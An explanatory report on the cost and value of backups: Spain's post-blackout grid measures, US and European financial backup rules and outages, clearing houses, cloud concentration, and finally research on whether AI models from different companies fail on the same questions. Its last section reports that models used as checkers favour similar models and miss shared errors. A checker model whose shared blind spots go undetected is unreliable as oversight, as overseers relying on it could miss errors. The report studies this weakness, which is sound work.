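Wind and solar plants can help sooner, because many need only new control settings. Until recently, they could not offer the service under the rules. By September 2026, 275 renewable plants with 13,380 MW of capacity were adjusting reactive power on request, according to El Periódico. But in July only 17% of Spain's generating plants had applied and qualified, even though a rule change in June had raised the payment. Bell's warning about similar software in British batteries would apply to these plants too.

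| Remedy | Cost | When it could help |
|---|---|---|
| Voltage control by wind and solar plants | Payments for the service, and some new controls | Already in use, but most plants have yet to qualify |
| Synchronous condensers and similar equipment | About €750 million for the 2025 package | Usually two to four years after an order |
| Batteries | About €800 million for 1,000 MW with four hours of storage, if storage costs €200,000 per megawatt-hour | One to two years after permits |
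| New cable to France through the Bay of Biscay | About €3 billion | Planned for 2028 |

Batteries cost more than condensers, but their owners can earn money by storing cheap solar power to sell in the evening. Batteries help with voltage only if their electronics respond to it. The cable to France should reduce shortages and let Spain sell surplus power, but it would do little to prevent a similar blackout. Damian Cortinas, who chairs ENTSO-E's board, said that doubling the capacity of the existing links would not have prevented the blackout or sped up the recovery, according to The Sun, a Malaysian newspaper. Buying more inertia, which Britain pays for, would not have prevented the blackout either. *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), from the British energy research centre UKERC, rejects both a lack of inertia and an excess of renewable energy as the cause.

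Red Eléctrica says it still needs one change before it can end reinforced operation, which is a limit on how quickly voltage can move within its permitted range. Until April 2025 it only had to keep voltage within that range, and Spanish rules had still not added the new requirement in September 2026. According to its head of operations, the conventional plants it had accused of failing to control voltage were complying well by then.

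Spain could also reduce the harm from the next blackout, whatever causes it. A few hydroelectric plants can start without outside power and then restart the rest of the grid. Sur in English's *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures* describes inspections of nine hydroelectric plants by the CNMC, Spain's competition and energy regulator. The plants had passed their start-up tests, but nobody had tested the next stage, supplying customers and other plants. During the restart after the blackout, some vibrated and shut down because the first loads were too small, and some plants in the restart plans were unavailable. If better tests cut the restoration from 16 hours to 12, they would prevent the loss of about 51,000 megawatt-hours of supply, worth €1 billion, in a blackout of the same size.

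### Who should pay?

ENTSO-E's panel did not assign legal responsibility, and it listed so many causes that each side can cite some against the other. In April 2026 Red Eléctrica insisted that it had not failed and said one plant was especially important in the sequence of events. A speaker at the parliamentary inquiry replied that companies including Iberdrola had warned the operator about abnormal voltages before the collapse, according to the record of the Congreso de los Diputados, parliament's lower house.

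By the anniversary of the blackout, the CNMC had opened 55 cases against companies, including one against Red Eléctrica with a possible fine of up to €60 million. Economía Digital's *El relevo de Cani Fernández en la CNMC deja en el aire* (2026) put the possible fines in all the cases at €558 million. El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026) reported that the CNMC was preparing the first fines in December 2026, for minor breaches. Only three cases were in the most serious category: one against Red Eléctrica's parent company, one against Iberdrola and one against the operator of the Almaraz and Trillo nuclear plants. According to Qué!'s *Las multas de la CNMC por el gran apagón eléctrico* (2026), about 50 cases were expected to close in March 2027, with Red Eléctrica's left until last.

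Even the maximum fines would not cover the €783 million, and fines go to the state rather than to customers. Companies that lost money have to sue to recover it. The oil company Repsol has signalled claims of up to €125 million.

For now, households on the regulated tariff pay for reinforced operation almost immediately through their bills. Customers with fixed prices pay when they renew, and their suppliers cover the cost until then. Iberdrola expected to pass on about 70% of the cost during 2026 and 90% by 2027. In November 2025 the government asked the regulator, the CNMC, to change how customers pay, but El Español reported a year later that the CNMC had made no progress on moving the cost into regulated charges. Portugal already recovers part of its own cost through such charges. Doing the same in Spain would spread the cost more evenly, but people who can't control the voltage would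 still pay it.

The companies that can control this cost have mixed incentives. Power companies with gas plants earn more while reinforced operation continues, even if some of their own plants controlled voltage poorly before the blackout. Red Eléctrica does not keep the money, but it would take much of the blame for a second blackout, so it has reason to buy too much protection. The CNMC gave it a reason to buy less by cutting its 2025 performance payment by 84%, partly because of its heavy use of gas (Economía Digital, *La CNMC castiga a Red Eléctrica por disparar el uso de gas*, 2026). Penalizing each plant that fails to absorb the required reactive power would address the cause more directly, and plants that comply would pay nothing.

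## How have financial regulators weighed the cost of backup systems?

In Spain, the grid operator ordered the extra protection and customers paid for it. Financial regulators usually have to persuade private firms to pay for their own backups, although other firms get much of the benefit.

US regulators had to weigh the cost of backup systems after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which damaged offices, computers and telephone lines in lower Manhattan. The damage disrupted clearing, which works out what each side of a trade owes, and settlement, which exchanges the securities for money. Michael Fleming and Kenneth Garbade of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that late deliveries of US government securities rose from about $1.7 billion a day early that month to about $190 billion a day two weeks later. A firm that doesn't receive its securities may be unable to deliver them to the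 next buyer, so one late delivery can cause others.

### How far away should a backup be?

In September 2002 the Federal Reserve, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, published draft guidance in the Federal Register (2002). They wanted the most important firms to have backup sites outside their main site's region, with separate staff, power, water and telecommunications. They also asked whether to set a minimum distance between the sites, such as 200 to 300 miles. BankTech's *Getting In Gear* quotes an unnamed SEC official who said this was only a question, but the industry opposed it as if it were a proposal.

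The Federal Reserve, OCC and SEC received about 90 comment letters on the draft of their *Interagency Paper on Sound Practices to Strengthen the Resilience of the U.S. Financial System*, and summarised them in the final version of April 2003. Most letters opposed any minimum distance between primary and backup sites, partly because firms wanted freedom to control their costs.

Another reason was that distance slows synchronous copying, which many firms used. In synchronous copying, the main site doesn't complete a transaction until the backup confirms that it has a copy. No completed transaction is lost if the main site fails, but every transaction has to wait for a signal to travel both ways. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond, so the wait is one millisecond at 100 km and almost five at 300 miles (about 480 km). A program that must record transactions one after another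 could handle at most 1,000 a second at the shorter distance and about 200 at the longer one. The 2002 draft put the practical limit at 60 to 100 km.

A distant backup site has to receive its copy of the data slightly late, so it may miss the last transactions before a disaster. A firm that wants to avoid losing any data and also be protected from a regional disaster therefore needs three sites: the main one, a nearby backup that is updated synchronously, and a distant backup that is updated with a delay. BankTech's sources thought only the largest firms could afford this.

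Staff were another large cost. If a disaster prevents people from reaching the main site, the backup needs its own workers, but firms called a permanent duplicate staff costly and inefficient. They preferred to train people who already worked elsewhere. Several also warned that jobs would leave New York. Some firms had paid for nearer sites before the draft appeared. Morgan Stanley, for example, had secured one in Westchester County, just outside the city.

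Some letters warned that strict rules could drive firms out of a market and leave it more concentrated. Backup sites have large fixed costs, which take up a larger share of a small firm's revenue. If a distant site costs $20 million a year and all the firms in a market together earn $1 billion, the site would cost a firm with a 30% market share about 7% of its revenue, and a firm with a 5% share 40%. If the smaller firm leaves, the market has better backups but fewer firms that can replace one another. The firms making this argument also wanted to avoid the expense, but their motives don't affect the calculation.

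### What the regulators kept

In the final paper, the agencies asked for backup sites that are far enough from the main site to avoid its risks and that don't share its transport, telecommunications, water or power, but they didn't specify a distance in miles. They also set different targets according to how much harm a failure would do, as the FAA does for aircraft systems.

| | Core clearing and settlement organisations | Firms with at least 5% of a critical market |
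|---|---|---|
| Recovery | Same business day, aiming for two hours | Same business day, aiming for four hours |
| Backup site | Well outside synchronous range | Dispersed, with room to weigh costs and benefits |
| Tests | Regular tests at every backup site, including links to members | Routine use or tests of their own arrangements |
| Deadline | End of 2004, with extensions in some cases | Generally within three years |

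The core organisations have no substitutes, and other firms can't complete their trades until these organisations recover. In practice, the agencies kept a minimum distance for their backup sites, because "well outside" synchronous range meant more than about 60 miles.

Asking for separate infrastructure addresses shared causes more directly than mileage does. Two sites 250 miles apart can be on the same power grid, and in August 2003 a single blackout spread from Ohio to New York. But an examiner can measure a distance on a map, whereas checking infrastructure means finding out which cables and substations each site uses. Financial regulators and telecommunications organisations later looked into mapping the physical routes of financial firms' circuits, and found it slow and expensive, as GAO's *Financial Market Preparedness* (2007) reports. (GAO is the US Congress's audit office.)

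The agencies did not estimate the total cost in the 2003 paper. They said costs would vary widely, suggested that firms combine the work with planned upgrades, and argued that customers would value a more reliable firm. Customer demand for reliability gives each firm some reason to pay for backup systems, but not to account for the harm its failure would do to people who aren't its customers.

### What the firms built

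At Congress's order, the Federal Reserve, OCC and SEC reported on progress in their *Joint Report on Efforts of the Private Sector* (2006). They described "significant investments" and judged that the financial system was considerably more likely to recover quickly. All but one of the core organisations had to set up completely new sites to meet the guidance, according to CFO, a magazine for finance executives. *Firms on target for sound practices* (2006) reports that most of the large banks and brokers had also put the guidance into practice. The agencies did not recommend extending it to more firms, according to Institutional Investor's *Agencies Don’t Recommend Expanding Scope Of Sound Practices* (2006).

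GAO found that all seven of the exchanges, clearing organisations and payment processors it checked could run their critical operations from distant sites or systems by September 2006, up from four in 2004. The distances ranged from just over 200 miles to more than 1,000. One organisation's backup, more than 1,000 miles away, could take over in under two hours with less than a minute of data lost. The main US clearing company settled $280 billion of trades on 11 September 2001, so a minute of its data would have covered almost $600 million if the trades had arrived evenly over eight hours.

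The quality of the tests varied. At least two of the seven organisations had run real business days from a site other than their main one, but another had never tried. One had made its distant site the main one because it thought terrorists were less likely to attack there than in a city centre. GAO pointed out that the new location might be more exposed to hurricanes or tornadoes.

When Hurricane Sandy flooded the clearing company's Manhattan headquarters in October 2012, clearing and settlement continued from other sites. The stock exchanges closed for two days. The New York Stock Exchange had a plan to trade electronically without its floor but did not use it, partly because many brokers had not tested it enough. The 2003 guidance covered clearing and settlement but not trading. In 2014 the SEC required exchanges to have geographically separate backups that could resume trading by the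 next business day, and to test them with their members.

### A backup of a different design

The Bank of England's main system for payments between banks settles each payment individually and immediately through accounts held at the Bank. It runs on fault-tolerant computers at two sites, and if the active site fails, the other can take over in less than an hour. A distant copy protects against floods and power cuts, but it can still have the same software fault as the main system, so the Bank added a third system.

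In February 2014 the Bank of England added a backup, the Market Infrastructure Resiliency Service (MIRS), run by SWIFT, which carries payment messages between banks. The Bank's *Background information about invoking the Market Infrastructure Resiliency Service (MIRS)*, last updated in November 2024, explains that MIRS uses different hardware and software from the main sites. The Bank mainly intends it for a failure of both main sites, including a failure caused by software or corrupted data.

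Several central banks use MIRS, so they share the cost of building it. SWIFT's *MIRS*, a promotional factsheet, describes the service as a cheaper alternative to a custom-built third system. The Bank also saves money by accepting fewer functions. MIRS can handle peak volumes, but it lacks the main system's method of matching payments to reduce the money banks need. Adding this method would make MIRS more complex and harder to maintain.

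The different design also has drawbacks when the Bank uses it. Before MIRS can start, banks have to check their balances and work out which payments went through. Depending on when the Bank decides to switch, settlement might not resume until after 2 p.m., the usual deadline for payments on house purchases. The Bank would then probably stay on MIRS for at least two days, because returning to the main system also carries risk.

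Waiting for a repair can therefore make sense. Suppose switching takes four hours, and engineers think the main system has an 80% chance of being fixed in one hour and a 20% chance of taking ten. Waiting takes 2.8 hours on average, so it is better than switching immediately. But if an hour passes without a repair, the remaining wait is nine hours, and the operator should switch. Someone who keeps expecting a quick repair may never use the backup. In October 2014 a software fault stopped the Bank's main system for most of a day. MIRS had been available for eight months, but the Bank repaired the main system instead and stayed open until 8 p.m. to settle the day's payments.

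MIRS also relies on SWIFT to carry messages, as does the system it backs up. It can help if the Bank loses its own connection to SWIFT, but not if SWIFT itself fails. Starting MIRS would not have helped in July 2024, when a fault at SWIFT delayed large payments in Britain for several hours.

### Ten hours without T2

The T2 system settles large payments in euros, worth an average of €1.9 trillion a day in 2025. On 27 February 2025 a defective hardware component slowed and then stopped both T2 and T2S, the related system for securities. The first problems appeared at 08:07, according to *On the treatment of settlement fails* (2025), a statement from ESMA, the EU's markets regulator.

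The European Central Bank's *TARGET Services Annual Report 2025* explains that a critical part of the storage system failed at the same time as the mechanism meant to take over from it, which the vendor called unprecedented. Engineers first suspected the database, so they made extra checks before moving to the second site. They were probably right to be careful, since a database fault could already have reached the second site's copy. Services resumed after 18:00, when T2 had been down for about ten hours and T2S for about eight. T2 closed for the day by midnight.

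Markus Ferber, a member of the European Parliament, told Reuters that the lack of an instant backup was inexcusable. An ECB official replied that the hardware did have several backups (TimesLIVE's *How Europe dodged a payment disaster in 10 hours of tech meltdown* (2025)). The backup inside the storage system failed with the component it protected, but the second site was able to run T2 once staff decided to use it. A different storage design might have prevented the outage, and faster diagnosis would have shortened it without any new equipment.

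The ECB drew up 20 actions covering technology, monitoring, decision-making and communication. The vendor issued updates to remove the weakness. The ECB had already overhauled its crisis management after several outages in 2020. It traced one of these outages to a software defect in a supplier's network device, according to Central Banking's *ECB says Target2 outage was caused by third-party network device*.

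Two more outages followed on 29 June and 6 July 2026. PYMNTS's *Europe’s Central Bank Suffers 2 Payments Outages in 1 Week* reports that the ECB blamed a recent software update for both. A second site with the same update would probably have had the same fault, whereas a system like MIRS would not. But the July outage lasted less than an hour, so it would have ended before such a system could start.

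The ECB measured T2's availability at 99.8% in 2025, above the 99.7% target despite the long outage. If T2 settles payments for about 15 hours a day, 255 days a year, the target allows more than 11 hours of downtime a year. Interruptions of just under three minutes a day would use up that allowance, and so would a single outage of more than 11 hours. Banks can easily work around the short interruptions but not the long outage, so average availability is a poor guide to how much backup to buy.

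Using the backup regularly can itself cause incidents. In October 2025 the ECB rotated the operation of its new collateral system between regions. Several problems followed over two days and delayed information that T2 needed about how much banks could borrow. Such rotations are still worthwhile if they reveal faults while the original site is available.

### One clearing house or several?

Regulators duplicate payment systems, but they have encouraged traders to concentrate their risk in clearing houses. After two parties agree a trade, the clearing house becomes the buyer to the seller and the seller to the buyer. If A owes B $100 million, B owes C $100 million and C owes A $100 million, the debts cancel out, so none of them needs collateral to cover a possible default. After the 2008 financial crisis, governments required traders to put many standard derivatives through clearing houses.

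Darrell Duffie and Haoxiang Zhu calculated the benefit of this concentration in *Does a Central Clearing Counterparty Reduce Counterparty Risk?* (2011). In their basic model, N dealers trade K types of contract with one another. The amounts they will owe on each type are uncertain, equally variable and independent. If dealers net all their contracts in pairs, each dealer's average exposure to the others' defaults is proportional to

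(N − 1) × √K.

The square root appears because gains on one contract partly cancel losses on another. If one clearing house handles a single type, the exposure becomes

(N − 1) × √(K − 1) + √(N − 1).

The second term is small because the clearing house nets that type across all the dealers. But each pair of dealers can no longer use contracts of that type to offset their other contracts. The clearing house therefore reduces total exposure only if K is less than N² / (4 × (N − 1)). With four types of contract, the condition requires at least 15 dealers. The table applies the model to 12 dealers and six types.

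| Arrangement | Average exposure, with no clearing house = 100 |
|---|---|
| No clearing house | 100 |
| One clearing house for one type of contract | 104 |
| Six clearing houses, one for each type | 74 |
| Two clearing houses, three types each | 43 |
| One clearing house for all six types | 30 |

If collateral rises in proportion to exposure, splitting the contracts between two clearing houses takes 41% more collateral than using one. If one clearing house would need $100 billion and collateral costs its owners 1% a year, the extra collateral would cost about $410 million a year. If the failure of a single clearing house would do $400 billion more harm than the failure of one of two, the split is worthwhile only if it lowers the annual chance of such a disaster by at least 0.1 percentage points.

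Nobody has a reliable estimate of that probability. Clearing houses failed in Paris in 1974, Kuala Lumpur in 1983 and Hong Kong in 1987, but all were much smaller than today's largest. The model is also simplified. One type of contract may be so much larger than the others that it justifies its own clearing house.

Having two clearing houses also doesn't give each trade a backup, because each trade is still in only one of them. The EU has moved towards a backup for interest-rate contracts in euros, most of which are cleared in London. Since June 2025, many EU firms have had to keep a working account at a clearing house in the EU, and the most active must clear some trades there. They give up some netting in return for another place to send new trades. The EU also wanted more control over a business that left its jurisdiction with Brexit, so the rule doesn't show that regulators think the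 extra safety alone is worth the cost.

### Surviving two defaults

Regulators mostly accept the concentration and require the clearing house to be financially strong. Under international standards from 2012, clearing houses that handle complex products or matter to several countries should hold enough money to survive the default of the two members that would cause the largest losses, even in "extreme but plausible" markets. Other clearing houses need to cover only one such default, although the EU requires all its clearing houses to cover two.

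When a member defaults, the clearing house covers the losses first with that member's collateral and contribution to a shared default fund, then with some of the clearing house's own capital, and then with the other members' contributions. When Lehman Brothers failed in 2008, the London clearing house LCH closed out its $9 trillion portfolio of interest-rate contracts using about a third of the collateral Lehman had posted.

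A much smaller default in September 2018 did more damage. Einar Aas, a Norwegian who traded for himself, had bet on the difference between Nordic and German electricity prices and could not pay when the gap moved sharply against him. His default took about €107 million of other members' money from a €166 million fund at Nasdaq's clearing house in Stockholm. The fund was supposed to survive two large defaults.

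Like the N-1 rule for power grids, the two-member rule sets the number of failures to withstand, regardless of how likely they are to happen together. Suppose a clearing house has 20 members, each with a 1% chance of defaulting in a year. If defaults are independent, three or more members default in the same year about once in 1,000 years. If one year in 50 brings a crisis that raises each member's chance to 20%, while the average across all years stays at 1%, three or more default about once in 60 years. Three small members may do less damage than two large ones, but a crisis also makes the defaulting members' contracts harder to sell.

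Clearing houses also share members. *Analysis of Central Clearing Interdependencies* (2017), by international regulators, covered 26 clearing houses and found that more than 80% of them shared members with at least ten others. If one large bank defaults, many clearing houses have to deal with it on the same day. Dividing the contracts among more clearing houses wouldn't remove this shared risk.

### When many banks rent the same computers

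Banks once kept their backups in their own buildings or at specialist recovery centres. In 2003, some worried that there were too few of these centres to serve everyone in a regional disaster. Many banks now rent computers from cloud companies, and the British Treasury reported that more than 65% of UK financial firms used the same four providers in 2020.

On 20 October 2025 a fault at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud provider, disrupted thousands of companies. Lloyds and Halifax customers in Britain had trouble using their banks, although the fault was in Virginia. According to Amazon, the fault began in a program that updates the internet addresses of a widely used database. Amazon ran three independent copies of this program in separate zones so that updates would continue if one failed. One copy fell behind and replaced a new list of addresses with an old one, just as another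 copy was deleting old lists. That left no addresses, so other software could not find the database.

Engineers restored the addresses in under three hours, but services that depended on the database took more than 14 hours to recover fully. The fault arose from an interaction between independent copies that were there for resilience. Scott Sagan described such interactions as one of the dangers of redundancy.

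Customers who had spread their computers over several zones in Virginia were not protected. A copy in another AWS region would have helped many of them, although some AWS functions elsewhere also relied on Virginia. Only a second provider would have been fully separate. Google's cloud had a worldwide failure in June 2025, and Microsoft's had one nine days after Amazon's. The three failures came on different days, so a service that could run on any one of the three clouds would have had a working provider each time.

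Many companies that use several clouds aren't protected against an outage at one of them, because they run different programs in each. If a payment needs one program at Amazon and another at Microsoft, it fails when either provider does. If each cloud works 99.9% of the time and they fail independently, such a payment works 99.8% of the time, compared with 99.9999% if either cloud could handle the whole payment.

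A second cloud can also be useful just for storing data. In May 2024 Google accidentally deleted the systems of UniSuper, an Australian pension fund with more than 600,000 members. UniSuper had copies in two locations, but the deletion removed both. Backups it had kept with another provider helped it recover, though members could not use their accounts for about a week. Google later said that some backups in its own storage had also survived. Storing a second copy of the data is much cheaper than keeping a second system ready to run, but recovery takes longer.

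### What a second cloud costs

Few independent figures exist for the full cost of using two clouds, because the cost depends on how a company built its software. A bank has to pay for the second set of computers, keep data consistent between the two, train staff in both systems and test every change twice. It also has to avoid features that only one cloud offers, or rebuild them for the other. Britain's competition authority found in 2025 that fees for moving data out of a cloud and technical differences between providers made it harder to switch or combine them, and that fewer than 1% of customers switch each year.

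Suppose a working copy in a second cloud costs a bank £8 million a year, and an outage like Amazon's would otherwise stop its service for 15 hours once every five years. The copy saves an average of three hours of downtime a year, so it pays for itself if each hour costs the bank more than about £2.7 million. Now suppose a copy in another region of the same cloud costs £4 million a year and would prevent two of those three hours. It pays for itself if an hour of downtime costs more than £2 million. Choosing the second cloud instead costs another £4 million a year and saves one more hour, so the extra spending is worthwhile only if an hour costs more than £4 million. This comparison leaves out the harm to everyone else when many banks stop together, which regulators have to consider but which doesn't appear in a bank's accounts.

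From January 2027, the EU's Data Act will ban fees for switching cloud providers, but companies that use two at the same time will still pay the cost of moving data between them.

### Does any regulator require it?

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, allows but does not require banks to use several cloud suppliers. Banks must have a plan for leaving any supplier that supports a critical function, and must weigh the costs and benefits of alternatives before they increase their dependence on one supplier. British rules also require banks to plan for a supplier's failure, but do not require them to use a second cloud.

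Both regimes also let financial regulators supervise the most important suppliers directly. In November 2025 the EU's financial regulators designated 19 companies as critical, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. The regulators can inspect these companies and recommend changes. A company that refuses to cooperate with an investigation can face daily penalties of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months.

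Britain's rules also took effect in January 2025, but they apply to a supplier only after the Treasury designates it. When AWS failed that October, the Treasury had not designated any suppliers, and the chair of Parliament's Treasury Committee asked ministers why Amazon was not designated. In January 2026, the committee complained that the Treasury still had not designated any.

Direct supervision of suppliers costs banks much less than duplicating their systems, and an improvement at one supplier helps all its customers at once. But supervision doesn't give those customers an alternative when the supplier fails. It may even strengthen the largest suppliers if banks treat designation for supervision as an endorsement, which EU and British regulators say it is not.

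## Do different AI models fail on different cases, and what does mixing them cost?

AI models from different companies may make the same mistakes, because developers train them on much of the same public text with similar methods. A company that adds a second model therefore can't be as sure that it differs from the first as a bank can be that its second cloud provider owns different machines. Researchers have measured how often models make the same mistakes, mostly with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions with known answers.

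### The same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, counted how often two models chose the same option on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Counting all agreement would be misleading, because two very accurate models agree on most questions just by being right.

The data came from 71 models on HELM, a set of benchmarks run by Stanford University, and 349 models on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Each HELM question has three wrong options, so if two models both answered wrong and chose at random, they would match a third of the time. When actual pairs of models were both wrong, they matched 60% of the time on average. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have nine wrong options, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

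More accurate models matched more often. On HELM, the estimates by Kim and colleagues imply a match rate of about 60% for two models of average accuracy from different companies, and about 74% if both are one standard deviation above average. Sharing a developer adds only two percentage points. On Hugging Face, the same increase in accuracy adds five points, a shared developer adds almost seven, and a shared architecture (the basic design of the network) adds almost eight.

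An operator therefore can't assume that a model from another company is a good backup. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 both got about 22% of the HELM questions wrong, and they chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of those questions. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two models, but a match this close suggests a common origin.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a different measure of similarity:

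similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two models each answer 90% of four-option questions correctly. If they were independent, both would be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, and they would choose the same wrong option on a third of that 1%. They would therefore agree by chance on about 81.3% of questions. If they actually agree on 90%, their similarity is (0.90 − 0.813)/(1 − 0.813), or about 0.46. The full measure uses the probability each model gives every option, not just its first choice. Goel and colleagues likewise found that more capable models made more similar mistakes.

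### When one model checks another

Shared mistakes are a particular problem when one model checks another's work, because the checker may approve an error it would have made itself. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge 39 models' written answers to difficult questions without seeing the correct answers. The judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them. After allowing for how accurate each judged model was, the correlation between similarity and score ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 across the judges.

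In one case, a large Qwen model used as a judge ranked a smaller Qwen model and a large Llama model from Meta in the wrong order. It marked 71% of the small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of the Llama model's, but on the multiple-choice version of the questions, the small Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

Kim and colleagues found a similar bias on HELM. Judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company. They also underestimated stronger models, because a judge can't recognise the right answer to a question it gets wrong. A company that uses a second model as a checker therefore needs to test the pair on cases with known answers rather than rely on the checker's own accuracy.

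### Too similar compared with what?

Jo, Garg and Raghavan argue in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) that such results depend on how researchers expect independent models to behave. (Garg also worked on the study by Kim and colleagues, and Raghavan on the two-firm hiring model.) The earlier measures account for each model's accuracy, but not for the fact that some questions are harder than others and some wrong options are more tempting.

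AI models tend to fail on the same questions simply because some questions are harder for all of them, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model of separately written programs. Suppose 20% of questions are hard, and two otherwise independent models each get wrong 60% of the hard questions and 5% of the others. Both are wrong on 7.4% of questions, whereas multiplying their overall error rates of 16% gives 2.6%. A researcher who ignored difficulty would therefore find nearly three times as many joint failures as expected, but the excess would disappear once difficulty was taken into account.

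Jo and colleagues allowed for difficulty with item response theory, a method that test designers use to analyse exams. It gives the probability that model j gets item i right as

Φ(aᵢ × θⱼ + dᵢ).

Here θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ is how easy the item is, and aᵢ is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. The function Φ turns the result into a probability. Jo and colleagues treated each answer option as a separate item, so that a tempting wrong option counts as hard to reject.

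With this baseline, most of the excess agreement on HELM disappeared, and some pairs of models agreed slightly less than expected. On Hugging Face, the excess also shrank, but some remained. Models there grouped more by developer and model family than by the subjects they were good at.

Jo and colleagues do not conclude that the HELM models are independent, because they had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers, and a blind spot that every model shares then looks like a set of hard questions. OpenAI's models seemed unrelated when analysed alone. Their similarities appeared only after the researchers added other companies' models, some of which could answer the questions that OpenAI's models got wrong. Jo and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement. The problem extends beyond the two studies they re-examined. They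 list Gorecki and Hardt's *Monoculture or Multiplicity* (2025) among the other work that compares real models with independent ones.

If two models fail on the same cases, the second is a poor backup for the first, whether the cases are hard or both models learned from the same flawed text. The cause matters more when an operator looks for a remedy. A model trained on different data might avoid a mistake that came from the data, but a case that is hard for every model may need more information or a human expert.

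### Can anyone predict which models will fail together?

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for signs of shared failure in how models write. They collected 50 responses from each of 38 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts and compared the texts with a compression program, which shortens a file by finding patterns in it. If one response helps the program compress another, the two share patterns.

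Two texts can also compress well together just because they use the same characters equally often. Tieman and Markou therefore shuffled the text within each response, repeated the comparison, and removed the part of the original result that the shuffled text could explain. The remainder measures how differently the two models arrange their text.

They then gave the models ten other benchmarks and counted how often each pair made the same mistake. They controlled for accuracy, similarity of meaning, and how often the remaining models gave the same wrong answer. Pairs whose writing differed more shared fewer mistakes on all ten benchmarks, with an average rank correlation of −0.22 (95% interval −0.31 to −0.12). Joint failure beyond chance was 48% lower among pairs with the least similar writing than among pairs with the most similar. Similarity of meaning by itself barely predicted shared mistakes.

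The effect is consistent but small. A correlation of −0.22 accounts for about 5% of the remaining variation between pairs, and the result was clearly different from zero on only four of the ten benchmarks taken separately. The effect also depends on the shuffling step. Without that step, pairs with less similar text shared slightly more mistakes. Tieman and Markou call company names a weak guide to independence, but they didn't test whether their measure predicts joint failure better than company names, or whether models chosen with it work better together. The method could help an operator draw up a shortlist, but a few hundred graded cases from the operator's own work would measure the overlap in mistakes directly.

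### When every model is wrong

Besides voting, operators can combine models with a router, which picks one model for each question, or a cascade, which asks a cheap model first and passes the question to a stronger one if the first seems unsure. In all three cases the final answer comes from one of the models, so it must be wrong if they are all wrong. As Chen (2026) points out in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, accuracy therefore can't exceed one minus the all-wrong rate, which is the share of questions that every model gets wrong. The most that an operator can gain over the best single model is

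best model's error rate − all-wrong rate.

Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers, ranging from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to small open models, on 330 competition mathematics questions. The best model got 83.6% right. All 67 models failed the same 17 questions (5.2%), so even a perfect router, which always picks a model that answers correctly if there is one, would reach only 94.8%, 11.2 percentage points above the best model.

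Researchers usually report the average correlation between pairs of models instead. Chen used that average to predict that all the models would be wrong on the same case only 2.1% of the time. Using each pair's correlation raised the prediction to 2.3%, still less than half the observed rate.

Comparing models only in pairs can be misleading, as an example with three models shows. Suppose each model gets 20 of 100 questions wrong, and any two of them have ten missed questions in common. At least two patterns of errors fit this description.

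| Number of questions | Pattern A | Pattern B |
|---|---|---|
| All three models wrong | 0 | 10 |
| Exactly two wrong | 30 | 0 |
| Exactly one wrong | 0 | 30 |
| None wrong | 70 | 60 |
| Right answer available to a perfect router | 100 | 90 |
| Right answer from at least two models | 70 | 90 |

The pairwise figures are the same in both patterns, but the all-wrong rate is zero in pattern A and 10% in pattern B. The last row shows why the all-wrong rate is not enough by itself. Pattern A is better for a perfect router but worse for a majority vote, because two models are often wrong together.

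The error in estimating the all-wrong rate from pairs of models grows with the number of models. Suppose all models fail on the same 5% of questions, and each independently fails on 20% of the rest. Two models are both wrong on 8.8% of questions. With ten models, the all-wrong rate is almost exactly 5%, and adding more barely changes it, just as a third identical channel adds little when a common cause disables all of them. A calculation from pairs assumes that difficulty varies smoothly, so it predicts that a large enough group will nearly always include a model with the right answer. In Chen's data, the observed all-wrong rate matched the prediction for two models, but for 67 models it was about 2.5 times the predicted rate.

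This evidence rests on few cases and comes from a single-author preprint. With 17 questions, the 95% interval for the all-wrong rate is 3.0% to 8.1%, and the 90% interval for the ratio of 2.5 is 1.7 to 3.4. Chen acknowledges that an earlier version of the analysis used an unsuitable kind of correlation and put the ratio at 32. The benchmark may also contain errors, and a wrong official answer can make it look as if every model failed a question.

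Chen found similar rates elsewhere. All 67 models failed on 13 of 298 harder mathematics questions, and a group of 18 models all failed on five of 63 programming problems. But on each of 130 multiple-choice science questions, at least one of the 52 models tested was right. Lucky guesses help to explain this, because 52 models guessing at random among four options would all be wrong on only about one question in three million.

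To check whether the multiple-choice format was responsible, Chen removed the answer options from 79 of the science questions and had five models grade the written answers. Every model then failed on the same ten questions (12.7%). Multiple-choice tests can therefore overstate how well a group of models would work as a safeguard when the models have to write their own answers.

Even the gain below the ceiling is hard to get, because someone has to know which model to trust on each question. Chen tried four routers on a group of 15 models and an easier mix of questions. The best router achieved about 9% of the possible gain, too little to distinguish from zero. Two did worse than always using the best model. The fourth, GPT-5-mini, was given a description of each model's strengths and sent every question to the best model.

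### Mixing models or repeating one

A company can also ask one model the same question several times and may get different answers, because a model's output is partly random. *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared this with mixture-of-agents, in which several models each draft an answer and another model combines the drafts into one.

The first test used AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a version of GPT-4 compares each answer with one that GPT-4 wrote. The strongest of six models won 53.1% of these comparisons alone, and the others won between 25.4% and 43.9%. Combining one draft from each of the six raised the score to 59.1%, while combining six drafts from the strongest model raised it to 65.7%. Repeating the strongest model gained about twice as much as mixing because none of the drafts came from a weaker model.

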